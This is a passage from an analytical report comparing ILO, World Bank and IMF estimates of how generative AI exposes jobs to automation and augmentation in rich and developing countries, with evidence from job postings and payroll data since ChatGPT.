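| All exposed jobs, Mali | 12% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Shop assistants, Poland | 6.7% | Nearly all | About 6.7% |
| Shop assistants, Guinea-Bissau | 5.1% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
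| Car, taxi and van drivers, Poland | 1.6% | All | 1.6% |
| Car, taxi and van drivers, Guinea-Bissau | 1.4% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed and 10% of the people in them have internet access, so 1.2% of all jobs are exposed and held by someone with access. Shop assistants make up a similar share of workers in Poland and Guinea-Bissau, but after adjusting for internet access, the Polish share is about 30 times as large. The West African surveys date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and more people have probably gone online since.

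Most of the connected workers in Mali seem to live in well-off households. Gmyrek and colleagues write that 26% of workers in the richest fifth of households could benefit from augmentation and that "only 22 percent" have the necessary access. The 22% fits the national total of 1.2% only if it is a share of those exposed workers. In that case, about 5.7% of workers in the richest fifth would be in augmentation-exposed jobs and online. If each fifth of households has the same number of workers, they would make up about 1.1% of all Malian workers, which is nearly all of the national total.

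Mali is an extreme case. Across the whole sample, people without internet access hold 66.9 million of the 441.8 million augmentation-exposed jobs, or 15.1%. Excluding rich countries, where almost everyone is online, raises the modeled share to just under a fifth, in both the 49 countries and the larger sample. The researchers think the true gap is larger, because they lack good data for many low-income countries.

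### Disruption before dividend

From these figures, Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may see job losses from generative AI before they see gains in productivity. The ILO made this warning the main point of its announcement of the paper. The argument needs four premises:

1. In poorer countries, most people in automation-exposed jobs are already online.
2. If the worker is online, the employer can automate the job fairly quickly.
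3. Many people in augmentation-exposed jobs are offline.
4. People who are offline cannot use AI to become more productive.

The evidence that automation-exposed workers are online is reasonably good. Among graduates in these jobs in low-income countries, 72% have internet access. In an earlier study, the researchers described the protection that poor connectivity gives such workers as a "small buffer", but in the conclusion of the 2026 paper they wrote "no buffer". The earlier phrase fits the data better, since more than a quarter of these graduates lack internet access.

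Mali may not fit the pattern. Only 1.2% of jobs there are both exposed to generative AI and held by people who are online. If 2% of Malian jobs were exposed to automation, at most 60% of the people in them could be online, even if nobody in an augmentation-exposed job were online.

The lack of access among people whom AI might help is severe in West Africa and much milder elsewhere, as the 15.1% figure shows. These people also may not need their own internet connection. The World Bank describes Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones, and Nuru, an app that diagnoses diseased crop leaves and can run offline. Each tool does one narrow job, so neither is much help to a shop assistant who wants to draft a letter to a supplier. But they show that people can get some benefits from AI before they have good internet access.

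Connecting the remaining 66.9 million workers would not guarantee that they benefit from AI. In a Kenyan trial that the World Bank cites, small business owners who could all get online received an AI adviser through WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, but weaker ones did worse, apparently because their owners followed generic advice that did not suit them.

### Home internet and the employer's computers

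The premise that employers can automate the jobs of connected workers is the weakest, because the internet data describe people's lives outside work. In Latin America and West Africa, the surveys recorded whether the household had an internet connection. For the rich countries, Gmyrek and colleagues used a question about everyday use of digital devices outside work. They chose it because it put access in Chile at 97.2%, close to the 97.4% in the household survey. But nearly everyone in Chile is online, so almost any generous measure of access would have matched.

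A payroll clerk may watch videos on a phone at home but keep the payroll in a paper ledger at work. To automate that job, the employer would have to digitise the records, buy software and train someone to check the results, and the clerk's phone doesn't make any of this easier.

The World Bank has better evidence on employers. It surveyed formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand that had at least five workers. More than 70% of these firms use standard business software, but only about 30% of their workers use a computer every day. About 20% of the firms had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% of US firms. Only 10% used AI agents or had automated a process with AI, compared with 24% of US firms.

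American firms are 1.7 times as likely to use chatbots, which mostly help a person with a task, and 2.4 times as likely to use tools that can take over a task. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that disruption will come first. The survey leaves out informal businesses and the smallest firms, where most people in poorer countries work, but few of those businesses employ clerks.

An earlier study, *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024), came closer to measuring conditions at work by estimating how likely workers in Latin America were to use a computer in their jobs. It used PIAAC data to relate computer use at work to occupation and other worker characteristics, then applied the result to household surveys from 16 countries. It estimated that 2% to 5% of jobs in the region were exposed to automation and 8% to 12% to augmentation. In nearly half of the jobs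 exposed to augmentation, workers could gain less from AI because they did not use digital technology at work.

That is about three times the 15.1% in the 2026 paper, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 2026 sample includes much poorer countries, and the Latin American study used older scores and a narrower definition of augmentation. Still, the difference suggests that far more people have internet access at home than have the equipment to use AI at work. Computer use, by contrast, understates access to AI because it misses people who use AI on a phone. In Nigeria, according to the World Bank, 21% of firms that keep mainly handwritten records use AI in some form, usually a chatbot on a phone.

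Home access is therefore a better guide to who might benefit from AI than to who might lose a job to it. Market traders use their own phones for business, so those with internet access can start using a chatbot today, while an office clerk's job depends on the employer's systems.

AI can replace outsourced workers largely regardless of their internet connections or local computers. About 1.3 million people in the Philippines work in outsourcing, many of them answering calls for foreign companies. An American bank can replace its call-centre agents in Manila with software run in the United States, without anyone in the Philippines adopting AI. The warning about early disruption is most convincing for outsourced work, and researchers have already found falling demand for some of these services.

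### The white-collar bypass

Gmyrek and colleagues also argue that clerical work in today's rich countries gave many women a way into paid employment and gave young people a first step on a career. Poor countries have few clerical jobs, but would normally create more as they grew richer. The researchers worry that if generative AI can do the core tasks, employers may create far fewer of these jobs, or none. They call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which factory employment starts to shrink while a country is still much poorer than earlier industrialisers were at that point.

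It is plausible that clerical jobs brought women into work, but the researchers do not test this. Their figures are consistent with it, as 17% of women in rich countries are in automation-exposed jobs, compared with fewer than 3% in low-income ones. But a comparison between countries today cannot show what caused the change. Longer schooling and smaller families may have brought women into work, and offices may then have hired them because they were available.

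In one respect, it is easier to believe that employers will not create these jobs than that they will soon eliminate existing ones. An established firm that automates its payroll has to reorganise the work and dismiss people, whereas a new firm can start with software and never hire a payroll clerk. The World Bank makes a related point in AI's favour, that firms built around the technology avoid costly reorganisation. Low wages, however, make automation less worthwhile and so give new firms a reason to hire clerks instead.

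The argument also assumes that the same people will have no other way to start a career. If the World Bank is right that AI could let people with less training do some professional work, women with a secondary education would have another way to start one.

According to the World Bank, the industries most exposed to generative AI increased their share of employment in developing countries between 2012 and 2023. In Kenya, finance, professional services, and information and communication technology provided 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. These data end too early to show whether generative AI is ending the shift of employment toward exposed industries.

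The World Bank's 4.5% figure could not reveal a bypass either, because it covers only existing jobs. If Zambia never creates 100,000 clerical jobs it would otherwise have had, its exposure to automation will still look reassuringly low. To detect a bypass, researchers would have to compare Zambia's clerical employment with what other countries had at the same income level, before generative AI existed.

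Even a partial bypass could matter a great deal because so many people will be looking for work. The World Bank expects 1.2 billion young people in emerging markets to reach working age over the next decade, but expects only about 420 million new jobs.

### The World Bank's more hopeful reading

The World Bank used the same exposure figures to argue that developing countries have more to gain from AI and less to fear. It cited the small share of their jobs exposed to automation, the scarcity of expert help, and the low cost of useful AI tools.

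The two readings differ mainly over who can benefit from AI. Gmyrek and colleagues ask whether the person in an exposed job can use it, while the World Bank also counts patients, pupils and farmers, who may benefit without using it themselves. In Bangladesh, AI-generated medical imaging increased the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye problems by 40%. The patients did not need a phone because the clinic had the technology. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560 each.

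Both examples are consistent with the warning about office jobs. Farmers in Telangana could get better forecasts while bookkeepers in Hyderabad, the state capital, lose work. Forecasting also uses predictive AI, which the exposure figures exclude, so its benefits are not evidence that people in jobs exposed to augmentation will gain.

The World Bank is less optimistic in its chapter on jobs than in the report's foreword. It says there that small, concentrated losses may have "outsized importance" where few good jobs are being created. It is particularly concerned about parts of the Middle East and North Africa, where youth unemployment in some countries exceeds 25% to 30% and many of the unemployed are educated. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have all tried to become exporters of services, work that foreign clients may now automate.

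The Bank has stronger grounds for optimism about public services, where gains have been measured. Gmyrek and colleagues' warning about office workers is more persuasive about who would be hurt than about how soon, because nobody has yet shown that the losses will come before the gains.

### Thin social insurance

The harm done by losing a job also depends on what the worker can fall back on. The World Bank discusses this problem in Spotlight 5, a short essay in the report. In low-income countries, three out of four people would receive no social protection benefits if they lost their job. Across developing countries, 1.6 billion workers have no social protection, and another 400 million would receive too little to keep them out of poverty. Low-income countries spend 1.6% of GDP on social protection, while upper-middle-income countries spend 6.4%.

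The World Bank also estimates in the essay that the group most vulnerable to AI, highly exposed workers and firms without the capacity to use AI well, accounts for about 10% of employment in developing countries, or about 43 million workers. These two figures do not match, because those countries have roughly 2.85 billion workers. Ten percent would be 285 million, and 43 million would be 1.5%. The percentage may refer to a smaller group, such as the employees of surveyed firms, but the essay does not explain the difference.

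Office workers are probably better covered than these totals suggest. Most schemes in developing countries serve people with stable, formal jobs, and a bank clerk is more likely to have such a job than a farmer or a street trader. But health cover, pension contributions and paid leave often come with the job, so a clerk who loses it may lose all three as well.

The World Bank therefore recommends benefits that workers can take from one job to the next. Rwanda's EjoHeza savings scheme, which people can use from a mobile phone, lets a taxi driver who takes a job in a shop keep the same account. Chile combines individual unemployment accounts with a shared fund. The Bank also suggests starting support automatically when warning signs appear, such as a sharp rise in unemployment claims from one occupation. That signal would work poorly in the countries that most need it, because few people there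 can make a claim. The schemes also take time to build, and EjoHeza took five years to reach three million savers.

Unemployment insurance would not help school-leavers who never get an office job because of a white-collar bypass, since they would have no lost wages to insure and no contributions to draw on. They would need help that does not depend on having had a job, such as the guaranteed minimum assistance the Bank suggests for some countries.

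## How the finding compares with earlier estimates

The World Bank (2016) estimated in its World Development Report that two-thirds of all jobs in the developing world were susceptible to automation "from a technological standpoint". Its 2026 figure for developing countries is 4.5%, and the share at risk is now higher in rich countries than in poor ones. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they concern different technologies. Most of the disagreement among later estimates also comes from differences in what researchers measured and the thresholds they used.

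### When the technology included robots

The 2016 figure relied on *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University asked which American occupations computers and robots could take over. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing those they were most confident about. They then took nine O\*NET variables that describe what they thought would be hard to automate: handling objects in awkward places, creativity and social skill.

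Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model on these variables and the 70 labels, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 0.7. By that standard, 47% of American jobs were at high risk.

A probability of 0.9 means that the model gave the occupation a 90% chance of belonging with those the experts had called automatable. It does not mean that machines could do 90% of the occupation's tasks, or that 90% of its workers would lose their jobs.

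Manual work often scored high because the technology being assessed included robots. Bricklayers had a probability of 0.82 and taxi drivers 0.89, while developers of application software had 0.04. In the ILO–NASK index, bricklayers score 0.09, taxi drivers 0.28 and software developers 0.53. The scales measure different things, but the ranking of these occupations has changed. Data entry clerks are near the top of both scales, at 0.99 and 0.70.

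Changing the list of exposed occupations can reverse the ranking of countries even if no one changes jobs. The earlier example used two invented countries with 100 workers each. If farmers, cooks, bricklayers, shop assistants, taxi drivers and clerks all count as automatable, 76% of workers in rich country A have automatable jobs, compared with 92% in poor country B, where half the workers farm. Under the World Bank's current list, the shares of workers in exposed occupations are 14% in A and 3% in B.

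In 2016, the Bank estimated that a larger share of jobs was susceptible to automation in several developing countries than in the OECD. Its estimates were 57% on average in OECD countries, 69% in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia.

In 2016 the Bank also published a second set of estimates which, unlike the 4.5%, were adjusted for the time that new technology takes to reach each country. Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017), which charted adjusted and unadjusted estimates for Africa, called the situation "not necessarily dire" because slow adoption and low wages would probably hold off job losses.

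Employment had changed much more slowly than a figure of two-thirds might suggest. The World Bank found that the share of routine jobs in developing countries had fallen by an average of 0.39 percentage points a year since 1995. At that rate, a fall of ten percentage points would take about 26 years.

The 4.5% figure covers generative AI alone, so the drop from two-thirds does not show that workers in developing countries have become safer from automation in general. If Frey and Osborne were right that robots could replace bricklayers, bricklayers remain at risk despite their low score for generative AI.

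### Four estimates since ChatGPT

The ILO published an early global estimate of jobs' exposure to generative AI nine months after ChatGPT appeared. For *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) used GPT-4 to score 3,123 tasks from the ISCO-08 occupational classification. The ILO and NASK added a survey of workers only for their 2025 index. Clerical work stood out in the 2023 study, where GPT-4's scores put 24% of clerical tasks in the highly exposed group and another 58% in the medium group.

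*AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs*, a summary from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, put the share of jobs exposed to automation at 5.5% in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones. The shares exposed to augmentation were much closer, at 13.4% and 10.4%. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond expected the greatest effects in richer countries because more people there have clerical jobs, which is also the main explanation for the World Bank's 2026 result.

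Most of the rise in rich countries from 5.5% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2026 comes from a change in classification rather than from AI's progress. In 2023 only occupations with consistently high scores counted towards automation, and many of those in the middle went into the "big unknown" category. The closest match to the 2023 automation group is now gradient 4, which accounts for less than half of the 14.2%. The 2026 figure also includes gradient 3, which therefore explains at least 7 of the 8.7 percentage points of the rise.

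The best-known estimate, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging market economies and 26% in low-income countries (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024, *Gen-AI*). Despite the paper's title, their measure covers AI in general, and it is based on the same index of human abilities that Lewandowski and colleagues adapted.

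The IMF's ranking of country groups is clear. About 46% of jobs are exposed in the least exposed advanced economy, roughly the same share as in the most exposed low-income country. But the IMF groups countries differently from the World Bank. Its chart includes 37 low-income countries and the Bank's list only about 25, so the IMF group must contain some countries that the Bank considers middle-income. Cazzaniga and colleagues also weight each country by its working-age population, so large countries count for far more than small ones.

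A year before its 2026 report, the World Bank published *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* (2025), in which Gabriel Demombynes, Jörg Langbein and Michael Weber summarise research on 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. They attached AI exposure scores to workers in labour force surveys. Payroll clerks were among the most exposed and roofers among the least. The largest group of workers, which included vehicle mechanics, had medium-low exposure. Average exposure was lowest in low-income countries and highest in high-income ones.

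Demombynes, Langbein and Weber expected AI's effects to arrive more slowly in developing countries, partly because many workers there lack electricity or an internet connection. Gmyrek and colleagues looked separately at workers exposed to automation, found that most of them were online, and warned of early disruption.

The ILO's 2025 study, which introduced the ILO–NASK scores, put total exposure at 34% in high-income countries, 25% in upper-middle-income, 20% in lower-middle-income and 11% in low-income ones. Gmyrek and colleagues cite these figures beside their own, which are about 32% for the richest group and 15% for the poorest. Both studies used the same scores, so the difference must come from the employment data, the countries covered or the way of averaging them. These differences reduce the ratio between the richest and poorest groups from 3.1 to 2.1.

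| Estimate | Technology | Source of tasks | What counts as exposed | Countries | Share of jobs exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2023 | Generative AI (GPT-4) | ISCO-08 tasks | Automation: consistently high task scores | 189 | High-income 5.5%, low-income 0.4% |
| IMF, 2024 | AI in general | Abilities listed in O\*NET | Occupations above the median score | 142 (125 in the main chart) | Advanced 60%, emerging 40%, low-income 26% |
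| World Bank, 2025 | AI in general | Task scores from earlier research | A score for each worker's job | 25 | Highest in high-income, lowest in low-income |
| ILO, 2025 | Generative AI | ISCO-08 tasks, with ratings from Poland | Gradients 1 to 4 | Global model | High-income 34%, upper-middle 25%, lower-middle 20%, low-income 11% |
| World Bank, 2026 | Generative AI | Same scores as ILO, 2025 | Automation: gradients 3 and 4 | 137 | High-income 14.2%, developing 4.5% |

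### How 60% and 14.2% can both be right

The largest disagreement in the table is between the IMF's 60% for advanced economies and the World Bank's 14.2% for high-income countries. Part of the gap exists because the two figures count different categories of jobs. The IMF's figure includes every exposed job, even those that AI might assist, so the comparable World Bank figure is its total exposure of 32.9%. Those two figures still differ by 27 percentage points.

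The World Bank explains the rest in note 48 of its report. In the IMF study, Cazzaniga and colleagues count an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so half of all occupations qualify. The four gradients of the ILO–NASK index cover only about a quarter of occupations. According to the note, using the median ILO–NASK score as the cutoff produces shares comparable with the IMF's. The Bank does not publish those shares, so readers cannot check how close they are. But the test changes only the cutoff, so it is good evidence that the cutoff accounts for most of the difference.

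A median cutoff also does not reflect progress in AI. If every occupation's score doubled, half of all occupations would still be above the median, and the IMF's 60% would stay the same. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that their measures only show whether an occupation is more or less exposed than others. The gradients use fixed cutoff scores, so more occupations can exceed them as AI improves.

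In rich countries, the estimated share of exposed jobs depends heavily on how many occupations the cutoff includes. Gradients 3 and 4 contain 12% of occupations and 14.2% of jobs, all four gradients contain 26% and 32.9%, and the IMF's upper half contains 50% and 60%. In each case, the share of jobs is about 1.2 times the share of occupations.

The same rule does not work in poor countries, where a large part of the workforce is in a few occupations with low scores. Crop farming accounts for only a few of the 427 occupations listed, but in some countries it employs more people than all other occupations combined. The cutoff therefore affects both the level of exposure and the comparison between rich and poor countries.

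Let E(c, t) be the share of country c's workers in occupations that score at least t:

E(c, t) = Σ w(o, c), over every occupation o with a score of at least t

The gap between a rich country and a poor one is the difference between their shares of workers in exposed occupations. Lowering the cutoff counts more occupations as exposed, which widens the gap if the added occupations employ a larger share of workers in the rich country. But the ratio of the rich country's share to the poor country's falls unless the added occupations are at least as unevenly distributed between the two countries as those already counted.

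In the World Bank's own figures, counting all four gradients instead of only 3 and 4 widens the gap from 9.7 to 12.2 percentage points but lowers the ratio from 3.2 to 1.6. If the cutoff fell to zero, every job in every country would count, so the gap would disappear and the ratio would be 1.

The published estimates follow a similar pattern when arranged from the loosest definition to the strictest.

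| Definition of an exposed job | Rich countries | Low-income countries | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (IMF, 2024) | 60% | 26% | 34 | 2.3 |
| Gradients 1 to 4 (ILO, 2025) | 34% | 11% | 23 | 3.1 |
| Gradients 3 and 4 (World Bank and its background paper, 2026) | 14.2% | Under 3% | Over 11 | Over 4.7 |
| Consistently high scores (ILO, 2023) | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.1 | About 14 |

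These rows use different scores and groups of countries, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one factor. With the employment data in the 2026 background paper, for example, the second row's ratio would be 2.1. Still, the general pattern is the one expected from the arithmetic. A gap of 34 points and a ratio of 14 are both accurate, and either could make the divide sound dramatic, but they come from opposite ends of the table.

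The World Bank's "more than three times as likely" is therefore a result for one particular cutoff.

### Complementarity is not augmentation

The IMF and the World Bank both divide exposed jobs into those that AI might replace and those that it might help. The World Bank uses a technical test, whereas the IMF's measure, *complementarity*, mostly concerns whether people would allow AI to do the work unsupervised.

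Cazzaniga and colleagues first assess how exposed an occupation is to AI, then how well its circumstances protect it. They use O\*NET's information on skills and working conditions, such as how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. An occupation with high exposure and strong protection has high complementarity. Judges are an example, because AI can analyse legal texts but few societies would let it issue rulings alone. Telemarketers are equally exposed but have little protection, so the IMF places them among the jobs at greater risk.

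The choice of definition changes which jobs AI is supposed to help. The IMF names surgeons, lawyers and judges as occupations that AI could complement. The World Bank's augmentation figure leaves all three out but includes shop assistants, market stallholders and taxi drivers.

Unlike shop assistants and taxi drivers, surgeons and lawyers are much more common in rich countries, so the two definitions produce very different comparisons.

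| Group of jobs | Richest group | Poorer groups | Ratio of richest to poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank: automation | 14.2% | 4.5% (developing) | 3.2 |
| World Bank: augmentation | 18.7% | 16.2% (developing) | 1.15 |
| IMF: high exposure, low complementarity | 33% | 24% (emerging), 18% (low-income) | 1.4, 1.8 |
| IMF: high exposure, high complementarity | 27% | 16% (emerging), 8% (low-income) | 1.7, 3.4 |

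In the World Bank's figures, the relative gap between rich and developing countries is larger for jobs that AI might automate than for jobs it might help. The IMF's figures show the reverse. They give advanced economies 1.8 times low-income countries' share of jobs at greater risk, and 3.4 times their share of jobs that AI might complement.

Gill claims that developing economies have more to gain from AI than richer ones. The IMF's figures support the opposite view, and Cazzaniga and colleagues conclude that advanced economies are both more at risk and better placed to benefit.

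Neither definition measures a benefit directly. Cazzaniga and colleagues describe their index as the degree to which a job is shielded from displacement, which is different from a gain in productivity. They caution that workers without AI skills may still lose out in jobs with high complementarity, and that higher productivity could reduce demand for some of these jobs. The index also depends on case-by-case judgements about what society would accept, which may vary by country. The IMF researchers point out that where doctors are scarce, patients may welcome an AI consultation that patients elsewhere would refuse.

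On the narrower question of which workers AI can help, the evidence favours a definition that includes professionals. The World Bank lists nine studies of productivity gains from AI, and eight concern white-collar work such as writing, programming, consulting and customer support. The ninth concerns taxi drivers using an AI navigation system, and it appeared in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have affected them. Augmentation exposure is nearly equal across countries only because it counts jobs in which there is little evidence that generative AI makes workers more productive.

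### How closely the indices agree

Box 4.2 of the World Bank's report compares six sets of occupation scores by three research teams. The ILO–NASK scores correlate most closely with the ILO's own 2023 scores, at 0.91. They correlate at 0.85 with the version of an American index by Eloundou and colleagues in which GPT-4 rated the tasks, and at 0.83 with the version in which people did. The correlation with an index by Felten and colleagues is 0.78 for AI that handles language and 0.65 for AI that recognises images.

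The 0.83 is the most informative of these figures because the American raters used a different task list and answered a different question from the Polish workers and the language model behind the ILO–NASK scores. The 0.91 is the least informative because the two ILO indices have the same lead author, use the same classification and rely on GPT-4. The lower figure for image recognition fits the pattern since 2016 that the ranking of occupations depends on the kind of technology.

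Two sets of scores can correlate this strongly and still disagree about individual occupations. The square of a correlation is the share of variation the two sets have in common, which is 69% for a correlation of 0.83 and 61% for 0.78. The remaining variation is more than enough to move some occupations across a cutoff. If the box weights every occupation equally, as such comparisons usually do, a disagreement about shop assistants would barely affect the correlation. But it could change a country's estimated exposure by five or more percentage points.

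The box also does not test the sharpest disagreement between the IMF and the World Bank, because it includes no measure of complementarity and covers specialised versions of the index by Felten and colleagues instead of the general version the IMF used.

The 2025 review by the Centre for European Policy Studies covered a wider range of research and found less agreement. According to Gmyrek and colleagues' summary, scores in twelve studies varied widely depending on where the tasks came from, how the technology's capabilities were measured and how the two were linked. The twelve include Frey and Osborne's study and other measures from before ChatGPT, so some of the variation reflects different technologies. In the studies of generative AI, clerical, professional and managerial occupations were consistently the most exposed. The review covered the ILO's 2023 index but not the ILO–NASK one.

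### What survives a change of index

Every estimate of total exposure to AI since 2023 is higher for rich countries than for poor ones. This result does not depend on Polish ratings, GPT-4 or the Bank's choice of cutoff, and the IMF's ranges for individual rich and poor countries barely overlap. It should hold for any technology that mainly does office work, because a larger share of workers in rich countries do that work, but it would not necessarily hold for robots.

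The finding that clerical work is highly exposed is even more robust, since Frey and Osborne also put clerks near the top of their risk ranking. Clerical jobs are the one large group that appears vulnerable to robots, conventional computer programs and chatbots alike. The World Bank's decision to put accountants and software developers in the automation group is less certain, because their scores are close to the cutoff and the Bank ignores the kind of protection that the IMF tries to measure.

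Some earlier findings about groups of workers also still hold. Cazzaniga and colleagues studied the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa, and in all six, people with more education were more likely to have jobs exposed to AI. Women were more exposed than men in most of these countries, but not in India, probably because many Indian women work on farms. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber likewise found higher exposure among women only in high- and upper-middle-income countries.

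The IMF researchers found that women's exposed jobs were split about equally between high and low complementarity with AI, so women faced both more risk and more opportunity than men. In the ILO–NASK figures, however, women's additional exposure is mostly to automation.

Studies have produced conflicting results on age. Gmyrek and colleagues found that younger workers were more exposed to automation, especially in upper-middle-income countries. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber found the highest exposure among older workers in wealthier countries and little difference by age in developing ones. Cazzaniga and colleagues found no common pattern, which they attribute to differences between generations in schooling and in the share of women who work. Exposure scores are therefore a poor basis for predicting whether AI will hurt younger or older workers first.

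## What has happened to jobs since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers can now compare exposure scores with several years of hiring. Employers in rich countries have been advertising fewer jobs in occupations where AI can easily replace workers. In developing countries the average effect is too small to distinguish from zero, but hiring has fallen sharply for white-collar jobs in South Asia and for freelance work for foreign clients. The job losses observed so far in rich countries are far smaller than one in seven.

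### Job postings in 84 countries

The World Bank's main evidence on job losses is figure 4.7 of its report, which draws on *Who Takes the Hit?*, a background paper by Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu. According to a summary by AMRO (2026), an organisation that monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia, the paper uses 555 million online job postings from 84 countries, half of them high-income. Lightcast, a labour market data company, collected the postings between the start of 2021 and the middle of 2025.

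Huang and colleagues divided occupations into two halves by how vulnerable they are to substitution, meaning how easily AI could replace the worker. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is:

effect = (V after − V before) − (L after − L before)

V is the logarithm of the number of job postings for the more vulnerable occupations, and L is the same for the less vulnerable ones. "Before" and "after" refer to ChatGPT's release. Small differences between logarithms are roughly percentage changes. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of anything that changed all hiring equally, such as a recession.

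The subtraction doesn't remove the effects of other events that hit the vulnerable occupations harder. The obvious candidate is the rise in interest rates, which central banks in many rich countries raised sharply in 2022. Hiring suffered most in industries that depend on cheap finance, such as software, so the researchers controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to monetary policy.

In high-income countries, postings for the more vulnerable occupations fell by 5.8% relative to the others, and the gap widened over time. In developing countries the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Nayyar and colleagues note that Lightcast's licence does not allow the Bank to share the postings, so outsiders cannot rerun the calculation.

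The study also controlled for exposure to generative AI, so it compares occupations in which AI can do similar amounts of the work but differs in how readily it replaces the person. The result is good evidence for separating automation from augmentation, at least in rich countries. It is weaker evidence for the Bank's dividing line between gradients 2 and 3, because the study ranks occupations by a separate measure and counts half of them as vulnerable, while gradients 3 and 4 contain only 12%.

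The 3.2 ratio between exposure in rich and poor countries would match the ratio of actual job losses only if employers everywhere cut the same fraction of their exposed jobs. Employers seem to have cut hiring much more in rich countries, so the gap in losses has probably been wider than the gap in exposure.

The World Bank attributes the difference mainly to slower adoption of AI in developing countries. A comparison of countries with similar incomes supports this, since postings fell more in those with greater use of generative AI, more years of schooling, better English and a specialisation in digital services trade. But these features tend to occur together, and countries that have them probably also advertise more of their office jobs online, which would make any effect easier to detect.

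### From fewer postings to fewer jobs

Employment can fall by much less than job postings do. Suppose an office employs 100 clerks and normally advertises ten jobs a year to replace those who leave. If it advertises nine, its postings have fallen by 10% but its staff by only 1%. Postings can also fall without any loss of jobs, because employers have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people quit.

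The 5.8% is also a drop relative to the other half of the job market. If both halves started with 100 postings, the vulnerable half could have fallen to 94.2 while the other stayed at 100, or it could have fallen to 97 while the other rose to 103. In the second case, employers are advertising as many jobs as before, and the harm depends on whether a would-be bookkeeper can do one of the new jobs.

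Job postings show a change early because an employer can stop advertising within a week, while dismissing staff is slow, costly and in many countries legally difficult.

The data's main weakness in developing countries is that they miss many jobs, because employers often hire through relatives and acquaintances and many people work for themselves. The World Bank cautions that the data do not fully represent these countries. This matters less for bank clerks and programmers, whose employers are more likely to advertise online, than it would for farm workers. Still, a statistically insignificant result could mean either that nothing happened or that the data were too noisy to show an effect.

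### The United States

The US data are the most detailed. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, by three of the four researchers behind the 84-country study (Liu, Wang and Yu), applies the same design to 285 million US job postings. Postings for the more vulnerable occupations fell by an average of 12% relative to the rest, about twice the figure for rich countries as a group. This relative decline grew from 6% in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18% by the third. It was about 40% in administrative support, which includes many of the clerical jobs in gradients 3 and 4.

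Payroll records avoid the problems of postings because they count people who have jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. They revised the figure to 16% that November. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

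The comparison accounted for changes that affected a whole firm, so a firm shrinking for other reasons would not explain this result. But a firm might have had a separate reason to hire fewer juniors in exposed occupations. Technology firms, for example, recruited heavily in 2021 and then had more programmers than they needed when interest rates rose.

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues looked for a wider disruption and did not find one. In an October 2025 report for the Budget Lab at Yale University, they found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had during earlier waves of technology, and that some of that change had begun before ChatGPT. Both this finding and the payroll study's can be true, because people in their early twenties in highly exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and their numbers could fall considerably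 with little effect on the national figures. The World Bank regards the evidence on AI's net effect in advanced economies as inconclusive, but accepts that some groups have lost work, including graduates in entry-level jobs, software developers and clerks.

If the payroll result is right, age is an important factor in who is at risk, and exposure scores don't account for it. The ILO–NASK index gives a 23-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old programmer the same score, and the Bank counts both towards its 14.2%, but employers seem to have treated them very differently. A decline concentrated among young workers also resembles the "white-collar bypass" that Gmyrek and colleagues fear in poorer countries.

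### China

The World Bank describes a study of Chinese job postings from 2018 to 2024 that found "nontrivial" displacement by generative AI. The effects were greatest for entry-level jobs, well-paid positions and highly educated workers, especially in larger and richer cities. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing office work, and the losses among new entrants match the American evidence.

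The Bank does not say how large the effect was, and its endnote cites the paper by Liu and colleagues, which is about the United States. The more likely source is *Now Hiring* by Lixing Li and colleagues, another background paper on the Bank's list, which studies how Chinese firms have adopted generative AI. Until the Bank corrects the note or gives a figure, the finding indicates only the direction of the effect.

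News reports show a similar pattern but do not isolate AI's effect. According to Newswav's *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption*, postings for AI-related jobs rose 74% in 2025, while a record 12.7 million university graduates faced lower starting pay and fewer openings. China's long property slump would also have hurt graduates.

The same article reports Citibank's estimate that 9.6% of Chinese jobs are at high risk of displacement by AI, rising to 13.6% for workers in their twenties. This is a prediction, so it cannot show that exposed jobs are disappearing. It does help fill a gap in the World Bank's exposure data, which leave out China. The 9.6% is within the 6% to 10% range that Gmyrek and colleagues found for men and women in other upper-middle-income countries, although Citibank may define high risk differently.

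### South Asia

Box 4.3 of the World Bank's report gives firmer numbers for South Asia. India has most of the region's people and exported services, but the box gives no separate figure for it. The box uses postings from 196,202 firms that were already hiring before ChatGPT. After the release, postings for jobs three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking fell by 1.6% relative to postings for jobs a quarter of the way up.

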